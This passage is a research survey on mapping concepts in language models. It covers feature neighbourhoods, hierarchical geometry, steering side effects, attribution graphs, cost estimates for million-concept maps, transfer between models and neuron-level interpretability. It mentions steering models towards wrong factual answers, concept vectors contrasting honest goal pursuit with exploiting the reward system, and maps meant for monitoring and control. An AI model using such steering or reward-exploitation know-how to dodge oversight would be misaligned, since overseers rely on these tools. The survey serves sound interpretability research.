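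In its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic measured the distance between dictionary entries by comparing which neurons appeared in their activation patterns, then looked at which entries lay near a chosen one. Entries near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. Entries near "inner conflict" included relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

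These neighbours are unlikely to be a coincidence, since so many of them are connected with San Francisco. But they are connected to the bridge in different ways. Alcatraz is near it, Newsom governs the state that contains it, and *Vertigo* is set in the same city. Distance is a single number that doesn't distinguish between these relationships, so readers have to identify them from their own knowledge. Anthropic took the neighbourhoods as a sign that Claude's internal organisation corresponds at least somewhat to human ideas of similarity, and suggested that this might explain its ability to make analogies. To test this, researchers would have to change the arrangement and see whether the analogies got worse.

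In October 2025, Hussein and colleagues at Google published a global feature map that shows all 16,384 entries of a dictionary on a flat page. They used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep near neighbours together. They then coloured the entries by cluster and had a language model name each cluster.

The page is useful for browsing, but like any flat map, it is limited as a measure of relationships. Perpendicular directions of equal length are all equally far apart, but at most three points on a flat page can be equally far from one another. With thousands of nearly perpendicular entries, the algorithm has to distort most of the distances, so a large gap between two clusters may mean little.

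Clustering algorithms can arrange almost any set of points, including random ones, into groups within groups, so the nested clusters on this map aren't evidence of a hierarchy in the model. A dictionary trained with a different random seed would also give a somewhat different set of points.

### Categories and hierarchies

Park and colleagues proposed a more exact way for a model to represent a hierarchy. As Nava and Wyart summarize it in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general concept plus a perpendicular refinement. Suppose "animal" is (2, 0), "bird" is (2, 1) and "fish" is (2, −1). The first number, which is 2 for all three, marks each as an animal. Steering from bird to fish adds (0, −2), which changes the kind of animal but leaves the first number at 2.

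This arrangement can show which concept contains which. The bird vector minus the animal vector is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector, as expected if "animal" contains "bird". The animal vector minus the bird vector has a cosine of about −0.45 with the bird vector, not 0, so the test does not show "bird" containing "animal". The test would work for kinds, such as birds and animals, but there is less reason to expect it to work for parts. Boston's vector should include everything that makes something a city, but not necessarily everything that makes something a state, because Boston is only part of one.

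According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Park and colleagues also found that a category with several members corresponds to a shape, typically a simplex, whose corners are the members' vectors. A simplex is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and the equivalent in more dimensions for larger categories. The shape alone is weak evidence, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and ten random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions will also form a simplex. Perpendicular refinements are weak evidence for a similar reason, since unrelated directions are also nearly perpendicular. Stronger evidence requires comparisons, for example with the same words assigned to categories at random.

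Nava and Wyart question what such a geometry would mean even if it is real. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. For example, "bird" and "fish" are each one step below "animal" and two steps from each other. They found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. They then worked out what vectors this pattern would produce in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it.

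For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve and idealised theory imply a cosine of about e^(−1.235 × steps), which gives the values below.

| Pair | Steps apart | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| bird, animal | 1 | 0.29 |
| bird, fish | 2 | 0.08 |
| bird, plant | 3 | 0.02 |
| bird, tree | 4 | 0.007 |

Perpendicular directions follow from this without any further assumption. Take bird + fish − flower − tree as the direction that separates animals from plants, and bird − fish as the one that separates birds from fish. Multiplying the two gives

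bird·bird − fish·fish − (flower·bird − flower·fish) − (tree·bird − tree·fish)

Every word vector has the same length in this theory, so the first two terms cancel. Bird and fish are equally far from flower, and equally far from tree, so each bracket is zero. The two directions are therefore exactly perpendicular. This result depends only on how often pairs of words appear together, since the theory doesn't store or use a hierarchy.

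The theory also predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad groups first and finer groups later. The first direction should reflect only depth in the tree, the second should split animals from plants, and the next two should split birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart confirmed this pattern in word2vec across many parts of WordNet, and found that it extended well to the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score its output tokens. They conclude that a language model's hierarchical geometry need not reflect a mechanism for handling hierarchies.

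The argument is convincing as a warning. If a method that can't reason produces the same arrangement, finding that arrangement in a language model can't show that the model uses it to reason about kinds of things. But the tests used unambiguous single words in simple branching trees, and the Gemma result concerns output vectors, not activations in the middle of the network. The model might still use a geometry it learned from word statistics.

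Both accounts also give each concept one fixed position. But Boston is usually a city and sometimes a rock band, so its category depends on context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work on numbers by Hu and colleagues, who argue that a concept consists of the relationships that remain stable across contexts. If that holds beyond numbers, a map maker couldn't finish listing the concepts before measuring the relationships between them.

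### Whether angles predict effects

Cosines would be much more valuable if they also predicted causal influence. It seems that they should, because if vectors v and w each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.5, adding v to an activation raises its component along w by 0.5.

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this by steering words. For example, they might push the activation of "piano" towards "beautiful", then ask the model whether it associates pianos more with soft or hard. They changed the activation by about a third of its length and only at the word's own tokens, so the change could affect the answer only through later tokens' attention to that word. The cosine between two axes strongly predicted the direction and size of the side effect that steering along one had on the other. Both side effects and intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, which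 Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute to its greater resistance to steering.

A map of similarities between concept vectors is useful for steering because it lists likely side effects. If the vectors for "beautiful" and "soft" are similar, adding one moves the activation along both directions. This can happen even if the model never uses one concept to arrive at the other, so the map doesn't show that the model goes from "beautiful" to "soft" when it reads ordinary text.

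Angles are less helpful in the experiments with injected concepts. The researchers added a vector to Gemma's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They also tried the difference between two concept vectors, and then the opposite of that difference. If the effect depended on a single direction, at most one of these two vectors should have led the model to report a thought. Both did for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well. Two vectors with a cosine of −1 can therefore have the same effect.

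Across all 500 concepts, a linear prediction from the vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in how often the model detected each one, while a prediction from dictionary entries in later blocks explained 62.4%. A concept's position helps predict its effects, but it doesn't capture a good deal of what later blocks do.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can use an attribution graph to see how one concept leads to another when a model produces a particular answer. The graph shows the dictionary entries that contributed to the answer, with arrows for their effects on one another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in 2025.

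Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Worcester is" with "Boston". The researchers replace the feed-forward part of each block with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the feed-forward part's output from its input. The computation then runs through a limited number of active entries, perhaps including one for Worcester, one for Massachusetts and one for "capital". A transcoder never matches the original exactly, so the researchers add an error term for the difference. They also fix the attention weights at the values the model computed for this prompt.

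With those parts fixed, the influence of one entry on a later one becomes a simple product. In the simplest case, entry i contributes

fᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to entry j, where fᵢ is the strength of entry i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the activation, and eⱼ is the direction that entry j responds to. If Worcester has a strength of 5 and dᵢ·eⱼ is 0.6, it contributes 3 to Massachusetts. Suppose "state" contributes 1 and the error term another 1, for a total of 5. The graph then leaves 20% of the input to Massachusetts unexplained, because an error term has no label. Researchers remove the weakest arrows and group entries with similar meanings, which makes the graph readable but leaves out more of the computation.

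The last step is to test the graph on the real model. If the answer depends on the Massachusetts entry, replacing it with the Texas entry should change "Boston" to "Austin". Without such a test, the graph describes only the replacement built from transcoders, which may reach the same answer in a different way than the real model does.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes a related graph that divides the effect of injecting the bread vector among dictionary entries. Entries about food and entries unrelated to bread both feed into a middle group, which suppresses "gate" entries in later blocks. These gates normally make the model answer that it detects nothing, so suppressing them lets it report the injected thought.

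The gates account for much of the model's detection of injected concepts, but not all of it. Across 100 concepts, restoring the leading gates to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers instead gave the gates their altered activity without injecting a concept, the model reported a thought at most 25.1% of the time. The middle group is harder to characterise, because it has hundreds of thousands of candidate entries and removing the leading ones had only a modest effect.

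An arrow in a prompt's graph describes influence on that prompt only, given its attention weights and active entries, so graphs from many prompts can't simply be joined into a map. The arrow runs from Massachusetts to Boston for the Worcester prompt, but from Boston to Massachusetts for "Boston is in the state of". An average of the two graphs would show influence in both directions, which is true of neither prompt. An arrow can also be missing because the prompt didn't activate one of the concepts, or because the model had another route to the same answer.

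Some parts of a graph recur. Gemma used the same main gate for different injected concepts, and removing the middle group made that gate more active for each of the six concepts in the published example, including trees and monuments. But all of those tests used the same question, so they show only that a mechanism can serve many concepts within one task. A causal map would need to record which kinds of prompt each arrow appears on, how often it appears there and which way it points.

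## What a map of a production model would cost and require

Suppose a company wants to map a million named concepts in one of its own models, using the method and test that Davarmanesh and colleagues applied to 512 concepts. Suppose the model has 80 blocks and activations of 8,192 numbers, like the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The table assumes one minute of extraction per concept, one vector per block at two bytes per number, and 50 test answers for each concept or pair (five questions, each at ten coefficients).

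| | 512 concepts | One million concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the vectors | 8.5 GPU-hours | 16,700 GPU-hours |
| Storing the vectors | 0.7 gigabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| Answers for testing each concept | 25,600 | 50 million |
| Pairs of concepts | 130,816 | 500 billion |
| Answers for steering every pair | 6.5 million | 25 trillion |

The first three rows grow about 2,000-fold, in step with the number of concepts. The last two grow nearly 4 million-fold, because each new concept forms a pair with every concept already on the list.

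### Extraction, storage and testing

UC San Diego reports that the *Science* team needed less than a minute and fewer than 500 examples per concept on a single Nvidia A100 processor. At a minute per concept, a hundred such processors would get through a million concepts in a week. UC San Diego doesn't name the model that was timed. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and an A100 holds at most 80, so the timing must come from a smaller model or a compressed one.

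A rough count suggests that using a 70-billion-parameter model wouldn't change the total much. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If a prompt has 50 tokens and an A100 performs 125 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, then the 400 prompts for one concept take 22 seconds of processor time. A million concepts would take about 6,200 GPU-hours, plus the time to fit the vectors. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, at roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training the 70-billion-parameter version took more than 2,000 times as much computation as running these prompts would.

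Davarmanesh and colleagues got their best results at this size with 1,200 prompts per concept instead of 400, which would triple the cost. But the prompts without a prefix can be the same for every concept, so the company needs to run that half only once.

The vectors for one concept take up 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 megabytes, so the vectors for a million concepts fit on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the activations used to compute them would take 400 times as much space, about 520 terabytes, but researchers could then try another algorithm without running the model again.

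The best available speed figures for generating the test answers come from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built EasySteer, a program for steering models quickly. On one Nvidia A6000 processor, it generated about 9,000 tokens per second with a 1.5-billion-parameter model while steering every block, compared with 640 to 1,450 for older steering programs. The benchmark's prompts allow 20 words per answer, or roughly 30 tokens, so fifty million answers come to 1.5 billion tokens. EasySteer would generate them in about 46 hours. If speed falls in proportion to model size, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, still less than the extraction. This estimate is optimistic because the speed test did not involve switching between thousands of different vectors.

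A judge that reads 200 tokens for each of the 50 million answers would read 10 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000. The control with ten neighbouring concepts would add $100,000. Fixing the coefficient in advance would reduce the number of answers to 5 million.

### Half a trillion pairs

Measuring the angles between vectors takes little compute even at this scale. One cosine takes about 16,000 operations, so an A100 could compare all 500 billion pairs at one block in about a minute, and at all 80 blocks in an hour and a half. The full table of results would fill a terabyte per block, but a list of each concept's 100 nearest neighbours would need less than a gigabyte.

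Measuring how often concepts occur together also takes modest compute. Measuring a million concepts on one token at one block takes about 16 billion operations, which adds 12% to the work of running the model. A million texts of 500 tokens each would take about 170 GPU-hours in total.

Steering every pair of concepts would require 25 trillion answers, even if both vectors in a pair used the same coefficient. By the estimate above, that would take about 1.1 billion GPU-hours, or more than a year on 100,000 processors. Most of that time would be spent on unrelated concepts, such as fear of buttons and the 1906 earthquake. Testing ten likely partners for each concept would require at most 500 million answers. Co-occurrence would be a better guide to those partners than cosine similarity, which would miss pairs like Boston and fear of flying.

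A large AI company could therefore afford everything in the table except the last row. It could not simply buy a correct list of names, a rule for when two names mean one concept, or a judge that makes no systematic mistakes. A person checking a million entries at one minute each would need 16,700 hours, or about eight working years. Checking 10,000 random entries would take about a month and would estimate the share of bad ones to within one percentage point, but it wouldn't show which of the other 990,000 were bad.

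### Generating vectors from descriptions

The estimates so far treat each concept as a separate job. *HYPERSTEER*, the second network that turns a description into a steering vector, spreads its training over many concepts. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation it needed to match ReFT-r1, which trains each vector separately at a cost of about 666 trillion operations. When they trained the network on c descriptions, the cost per description, in trillions of operations, closely followed

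cost(c) = 88 + 1,521 e^(−0.0034c)

This gives about 1,560 for 10 descriptions, 370 for 500 and 88 for 16,000. The network becomes the cheaper option at about 280 descriptions. The curve is almost flat beyond about 2,000, so training on a million descriptions would still cost about 62 times as much as training on 16,000.

The bigger saving comes from generating vectors for descriptions outside the network's training set. Each of those needs only a run of the network, whereas each training description needs 72 example responses. A company could train on 16,000 descriptions and generate the other 984,000 vectors, which would avoid collecting about 71 million examples.

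A map would need the version of the network that makes one fixed vector per description. On descriptions absent from its training, this version matched ReFT-r1 on the larger Gemma model but scored 0.37 on the smaller one, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.51. ReFT-r1 had an advantage because it was trained on the concepts used to test it.

More training descriptions would probably help. Scores for unseen descriptions rose by a roughly constant amount each time Sun and colleagues multiplied the training set by the same factor. If that continued, going from 16,000 descriptions to a million would raise scores by a little under twice as much as a tenfold increase would.

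These vectors suit control better than mapping, because the network learns to produce the requested text, not to find directions the model already uses. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some of the similarity between vectors for different descriptions comes from shared wording, which would distort a map of relationships. Their largest network for the smaller Gemma had almost as many parameters as Gemma itself. If that proportion held, mapping a 70-billion-parameter model would require training a network of about the same size.

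### Synthetic stories and single prompts

A language model can also write the examples. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues did this in *From Stories to Features* (2026) for 1,036 pairs of opposites that matter for AI safety, such as pursuing a goal honestly and exploiting the reward system. Two language models worked from a one-sentence description to write 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, in five languages and ten genres. Difference in means then gave one vector per pair. Steering scored between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2 at the best setting for each of three chat models, on a scale adapted from *AxBench*. The prompts were about each pair's theme, which made the task easier than it is with *AxBench*'s ordinary instructions.

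The stories cost about $500 in total, or $0.48 per pair. Scherbakov and colleagues think the approach could extend to millions of concepts, and a million pairs would cost $480,000 at that price. Processing the stories would also take more compute than the targeted search above. If a story has 300 tokens, 2,000 stories contain 30 times as many tokens as 400 short prompts, and running the stories for a million pairs through a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 190,000 GPU-hours. So far the evidence comes only from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

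A map maker could use fewer stories, but the right number depends on the purpose. Two vectors for the same pair, extracted from separate sets of eight stories per side, each separated new stories fairly well, but the cosine between them was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and the stories for a million pairs would cost about $61,000.

Unstable vectors affect measured relationships between concepts more than they affect detection. If the errors in different vectors are independent, the measured cosine between two concepts is roughly the true cosine multiplied by the agreement between repeated extractions of the same concept. A true cosine of 0.6 between Boston and Massachusetts would measure about 0.26 with eight stories per side and 0.55 with 128. Using too few stories to save money could therefore make most related concepts look nearly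 unrelated on the map.

The extraction method that needs the least compute runs one new prompt per concept and reuses the same comparison prompts. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used "Tell me about" prompts, with 152 neutral words for comparison. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used such prompts in much the same way. At 20 tokens per prompt, extracting a million vectors at one block of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about six GPU-hours.

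Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to report when someone had injected one of these vectors and to name its concept, then tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Llama 3 70B detected 87% of the injections and named the right concept in 68.5% of trials. This shows that a trained model can usually recognise the concept in a vector, but not that the vector would pass a steering test. Accidents of wording can also affect a vector from a single prompt much more than one from 400. It would be sensible to extract every concept from a single prompt first, then use more prompts for the ones that fail.

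### Who can reach the activations

Every method here needs access to the model's activations, which kept the *Science* team from testing closed models such as Claude. The companies that run such models have that access. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite 2025 experiments in which Lindsey injected concept vectors into production Claude models. An outside auditor could write the list of concepts and the test questions, but would need the company to run the extraction or grant access to the weights.

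The attention-guided method also requires attention weights, but much of the software that runs large models saves memory by computing attention in small pieces and never storing the full matrix. For short prompts, researchers can run the extraction with slower code that keeps the matrix. This is harder for long conversations. With 100,000 tokens and 64 attention heads, the matrices for one block would take up to 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. But the method uses only the rows for the four formatting markers, and a modified program could compute those rows separately, using about 51 megabytes per block.

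Changes to attention itself are more serious. In a model with sparse attention, each token attends to only some earlier tokens. If none of the markers can attend to the prefix at some block, their attention to it is zero for every prompt and the soft labels contain nothing to learn from, even though information about the prefix might still reach the markers through other tokens. Some other models replace standard attention in many or all of their blocks with a running summary of the text, so they have no comparable weights to read there. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen2.5 models, which use standard attention throughout.

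Neither change prevents extraction by other methods. Scherbakov and colleagues average over all of a story's tokens after the first 50, so their method requires neither attention weights nor a choice of marker. When they presented the same stories in five formats to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average cosine similarity between vectors from any two formats was between 0.92 and 0.97. That is encouraging, given how much the choice of marker mattered for the 512 concepts, but similar vectors can still differ in how well they steer.

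### Routing and long reasoning

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a block contains many feed-forward parts called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. The model therefore needs less computation for its size, but steering can be less predictable, because changing an activation can also change which experts the router selects.

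Take the activation (3, 1) and the sadness vector (0.6, 0.8) again. Suppose a router scores expert A as the activation's first number and expert B as twice its second, then uses the expert with the higher score. Without steering, the router picks A, 3 to 2. With a steering coefficient of 0.9 it still picks A, 3.54 to 3.44, but at 1.1 it picks B, 3.76 to 3.66. A small increase in strength would then send the token through different weights, so an entry for such a model should record whether steering changes the choice of experts. EasySteer can read the router's scores and change them directly.

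Models that reason at length before answering take more compute to test. If each of the 50 million answers came with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the model would generate more than 100 billion tokens instead of 1.5 billion. At EasySteer's speed for longer texts, and with the same allowance for model size, that would take almost 190,000 GPU-hours, about eleven times as many as the extraction.

It also changes what a test has to show, because a vector that acts on thousands of consecutive tokens could alter the reasoning, the answer or both, and 20-word answers reveal little about that. Xu and colleagues report that steering against overthinking improved accuracy and cut the number of tokens by 40%. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors related to uncertainty behaved differently in correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both results concern a few chosen traits, so they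 don't show how hundreds of concepts would behave.

### Setting the strength for each model

A steering coefficient from one model is of little use in another. The 512 concepts needed coefficients of at most 1 in Llama, with nearly all blocks steered, and up to 21 in Qwen. Even within one model, the useful range depends on how many blocks researchers steer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the range ended at 0.58 when Davarmanesh and colleagues steered every block but the first, while the experiment with selected blocks used coefficients up to 6.

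Much of the difference between models comes from the size of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how widely activations vary within a class of similar texts in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Typical distances between activations are therefore more than 600 times larger in Gemma, so a push large enough to overwhelm Llama would have no noticeable effect on Gemma.

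The simplest correction is to set the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's usual length. If activations at a block are typically 40 units long, a setting of 0.25 adds a vector 10 units long. Scherbakov and colleagues used this scale for three chat models and tried only 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Their average scores for each model use the same block and strength for all the concepts, which suggests a large map might not need a separate search for every entry.

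Sadeghi and Becker add a second control. They raise each vector's strength until the average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences, measured by KL divergence, reaches a fixed limit. Two vectors then have the same side effect on unrelated text, and the better one expresses more of its concept. Setting the strength this way doesn't require a judge. But testing six strengths on 100 neutral sentences would take 600 short runs per concept, more than the 400 prompts for the extraction.

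Their comparison also suggests storing two vectors per concept. They started from the difference in means and adjusted it for the spread within each group of texts:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹(mean with concept − mean without), rescaled to length 1

Here S is the covariance within the groups, I is the identity matrix and λ controls the size of the adjustment. For the four activations from the section on extraction, the difference in means points along (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the concept and cheerfulness. With λ set to the average variance, 1.25, the adjustment gives (0.95, 0.32), because activations within each group vary in cheerfulness but not in the first number. Sadeghi and Becker found that adjusted directions detected truthfulness and sentiment best, while directions closer to the plain difference steered best. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, block and concept. A map for both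 monitoring and control would therefore need two directions per concept, which would take about 2.6 terabytes instead of 1.3.

### After fine-tuning or a new release

Companies often replace or retrain a production model within months, so how long a map lasts matters as much as its price. Light changes to a model may leave much of what was mapped intact, as chat training did with the attention heads that Su, Kempe and Ullrich found in Gemma 2 2B.

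Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that fine-tuning can change how often steering succeeds. They fine-tuned five models to detect injected vectors, then tried to steer the original and fine-tuned versions towards wrong answers to factual questions. They extracted new vectors for each version and gave them equal lengths. Steering succeeded more often in every fine-tuned model than in its original, rising from 14% to 40% in Gemma 2 9B and from 24% to 29% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A test score or coefficient from the original model would therefore have been wrong for the fine-tuned one, even with new vectors. This fine-tuning was unusually disruptive, since Gemma's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 83% to 13%, and the experiment doesn't show whether the old vectors would still have worked.

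A new release may have activations of a different width, in which case the old vectors don't even fit. Researchers can try to translate them. They run the same ordinary texts through both models and fit a matrix M and a constant c so that

h_new ≈ M h_old + c

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant in the affine map between models cancels and v becomes Mv. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model and translating them for a large one, but it adds the constant to each translated vector. That would give them all the same extra component and could distort the cosines between them.

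Detectors need a different rule. The natural way to use an old detector w on the new model is to translate each new activation h_new back with a reverse matrix N and apply w to the result. Since w·(N h_new) equals (Nᵀw)·h_new, the translated detector is Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker used both rules to move the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The translated detectors kept between 81% and 91% of the above-chance performance of the new model's own detectors. For example, if the new model's own detector separates true from false texts with a score of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, a translated detector that scores 0.84 keeps 0.34 of 0.40, or 85%. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than detectors did in 11 of 12 cases, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. A translated map might therefore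 be good enough for monitoring before it is good enough for control.

Translation is easier between closely related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the translation using the vectors that two models use to score output tokens, which avoids running text through either model. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version. How well a vector transfers also depends on the concept. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), translated vectors made a model answer in some languages but not others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for instructions about format transferred less well. If rarity matters for other concepts too, the rare concepts that make up most of a million-concept map would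 transfer worst.

A translation should therefore be tested on concepts that weren't used to fit it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this by fitting a rotation on one set of concept vectors, then steering with concepts from another set whose words have different stems. It compares the results with those from the receiving model's own vectors, random directions and a rotation fitted to mismatched pairs. If two models differed only by a rotation, the angles between concept vectors would be the same in both, so a list of similarities between concepts would carry over even though every vector had changed.

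An outsider can't use translation to map a closed model, because fitting M takes activations or token vectors from both models. The company itself could do it with very little compute. Once it had the matrices, an A100 could translate a million vectors at all 80 blocks in about a minute and a half. But translation replaces only the extraction, and the company would still have to test the translated vectors. It could check whether the map as a whole had survived by testing a sample of 10,000, but to learn which entries had failed, it would need all 50 million answers again.

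## Maps built on neurons, vocabulary and trained-in concepts

Every map entry described so far depends on something researchers added to the model, either a list of names with matching prompts or a second network trained to build a dictionary. In 2026, several teams started instead from the model's own neurons, the words in its vocabulary, or named concepts that a company builds into the model during training.

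### What a neuron adds to an activation

The feed-forward part of each block is made of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from a token's activation, its strength a, and adds that multiple of a fixed output vector w:

feed-forward(h) = Σ aᵢwᵢ

In most current models, the strength is the product of two factors:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), with SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^−x)

The first factor works as a gate. If g·h is 2, the gate is 1.76, so the strength is 1.76 when u·h is 1 and −1.76 when u·h is −1. If g·h is −4, the gate is almost closed, so the strength stays close to zero. One neuron can therefore add w on some texts and −w on others. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

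Neurons avoid several problems with learned dictionaries. A model has a fixed set of neurons, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size, and the set doesn't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. The neurons' contributions also add up exactly to the feed-forward part's output, so there is no reconstruction error. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 blocks with 28,672 neurons each, about 2.3 million in total.

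### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Most researchers had moved away from neurons by 2023, because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a 2023 study of a small one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project he started at OpenAI that year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. Superposition could explain this mixing, since a network with more concepts than neurons might have to put unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

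*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes two further objections. A model seems to represent the same concept differently from block to block, which would make neurons in different blocks hard to compare. Each fact also seems to be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron would explain how the model recalls it.

The early evidence was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for more than 100 features in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early blocks represented many features through combinations of neurons, but middle blocks had neurons that each seemed to represent a single higher-level feature.

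### Cammarata's working hypothesis

Cammarata published his essay in October 2026 at Goodfire, an AI startup, and calls it a working hypothesis. He argues that most neurons are legible in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that he and others had misread the classic examples of neurons that seem to mix unrelated uses. He thinks most of these apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

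Cammarata's most direct evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, where larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of room caused the mixing, the smaller versions should have combined more unrelated things instead. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but it may not apply to language models, which have far more to store than a model that sorts photographs.

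Cammarata estimates that in language models about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds a new check of GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project.

| Model | Year of study | What was counted | Share interpreted |
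|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | 500 random neurons | about 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | poles | about 90% with one main job |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both. Counting poles also makes the last figure easier to reach, because a neuron with a different function at each pole counts as two successes. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi likewise says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, though he considers the work important. Cammarata himself warns that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what researchers regard as one thing.

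Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still look mixed to him.

The cat-and-car neuron illustrates their disagreement. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes that also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Rounded shapes suppress it. This description makes predictions that can fail, whereas a vague enough one could fit any list of images. The neuron responds to pool tables, for instance, but not to the face of a dobermann. Even so, it doesn't provide an entry for cats, because a neuron can detect a single feature that isn't the concept on the list.

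### Testing descriptions by prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, tests such descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers first measured how much of a neuron's activity needs explaining. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron strengths to zero on each run raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from the small share of tokens on which it is very active. It is less clear whether 2.9% is a small increase, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Comparing the result with a model trained on less compute, as Gao and colleagues did, would be more informative.

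AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron activated on each token where it was highly active. Replacing the real activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. New texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

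The comparison with random text makes the first result look more useful for monitoring than it is. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 50 that don't activate the neuron and usually the one that does, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A description that is too broad is less likely to pass the simulation test. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons mix meanings.

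Neurons may also make it easier to trace how one concept leads to another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder entries. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. An attribution graph built from neurons doesn't need transcoders, so it avoids the error terms they introduce.

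### Reading what a neuron contributes

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program that revisit the older objections by looking at a neuron's output vector as well as the texts that activate it. They read that vector with the J-lens, which turns a direction in activation space into a list of words it tends to make the model write.

One neuron in block 28 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 shows why a neuron's output matters. It is active when the model recalls the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by these inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

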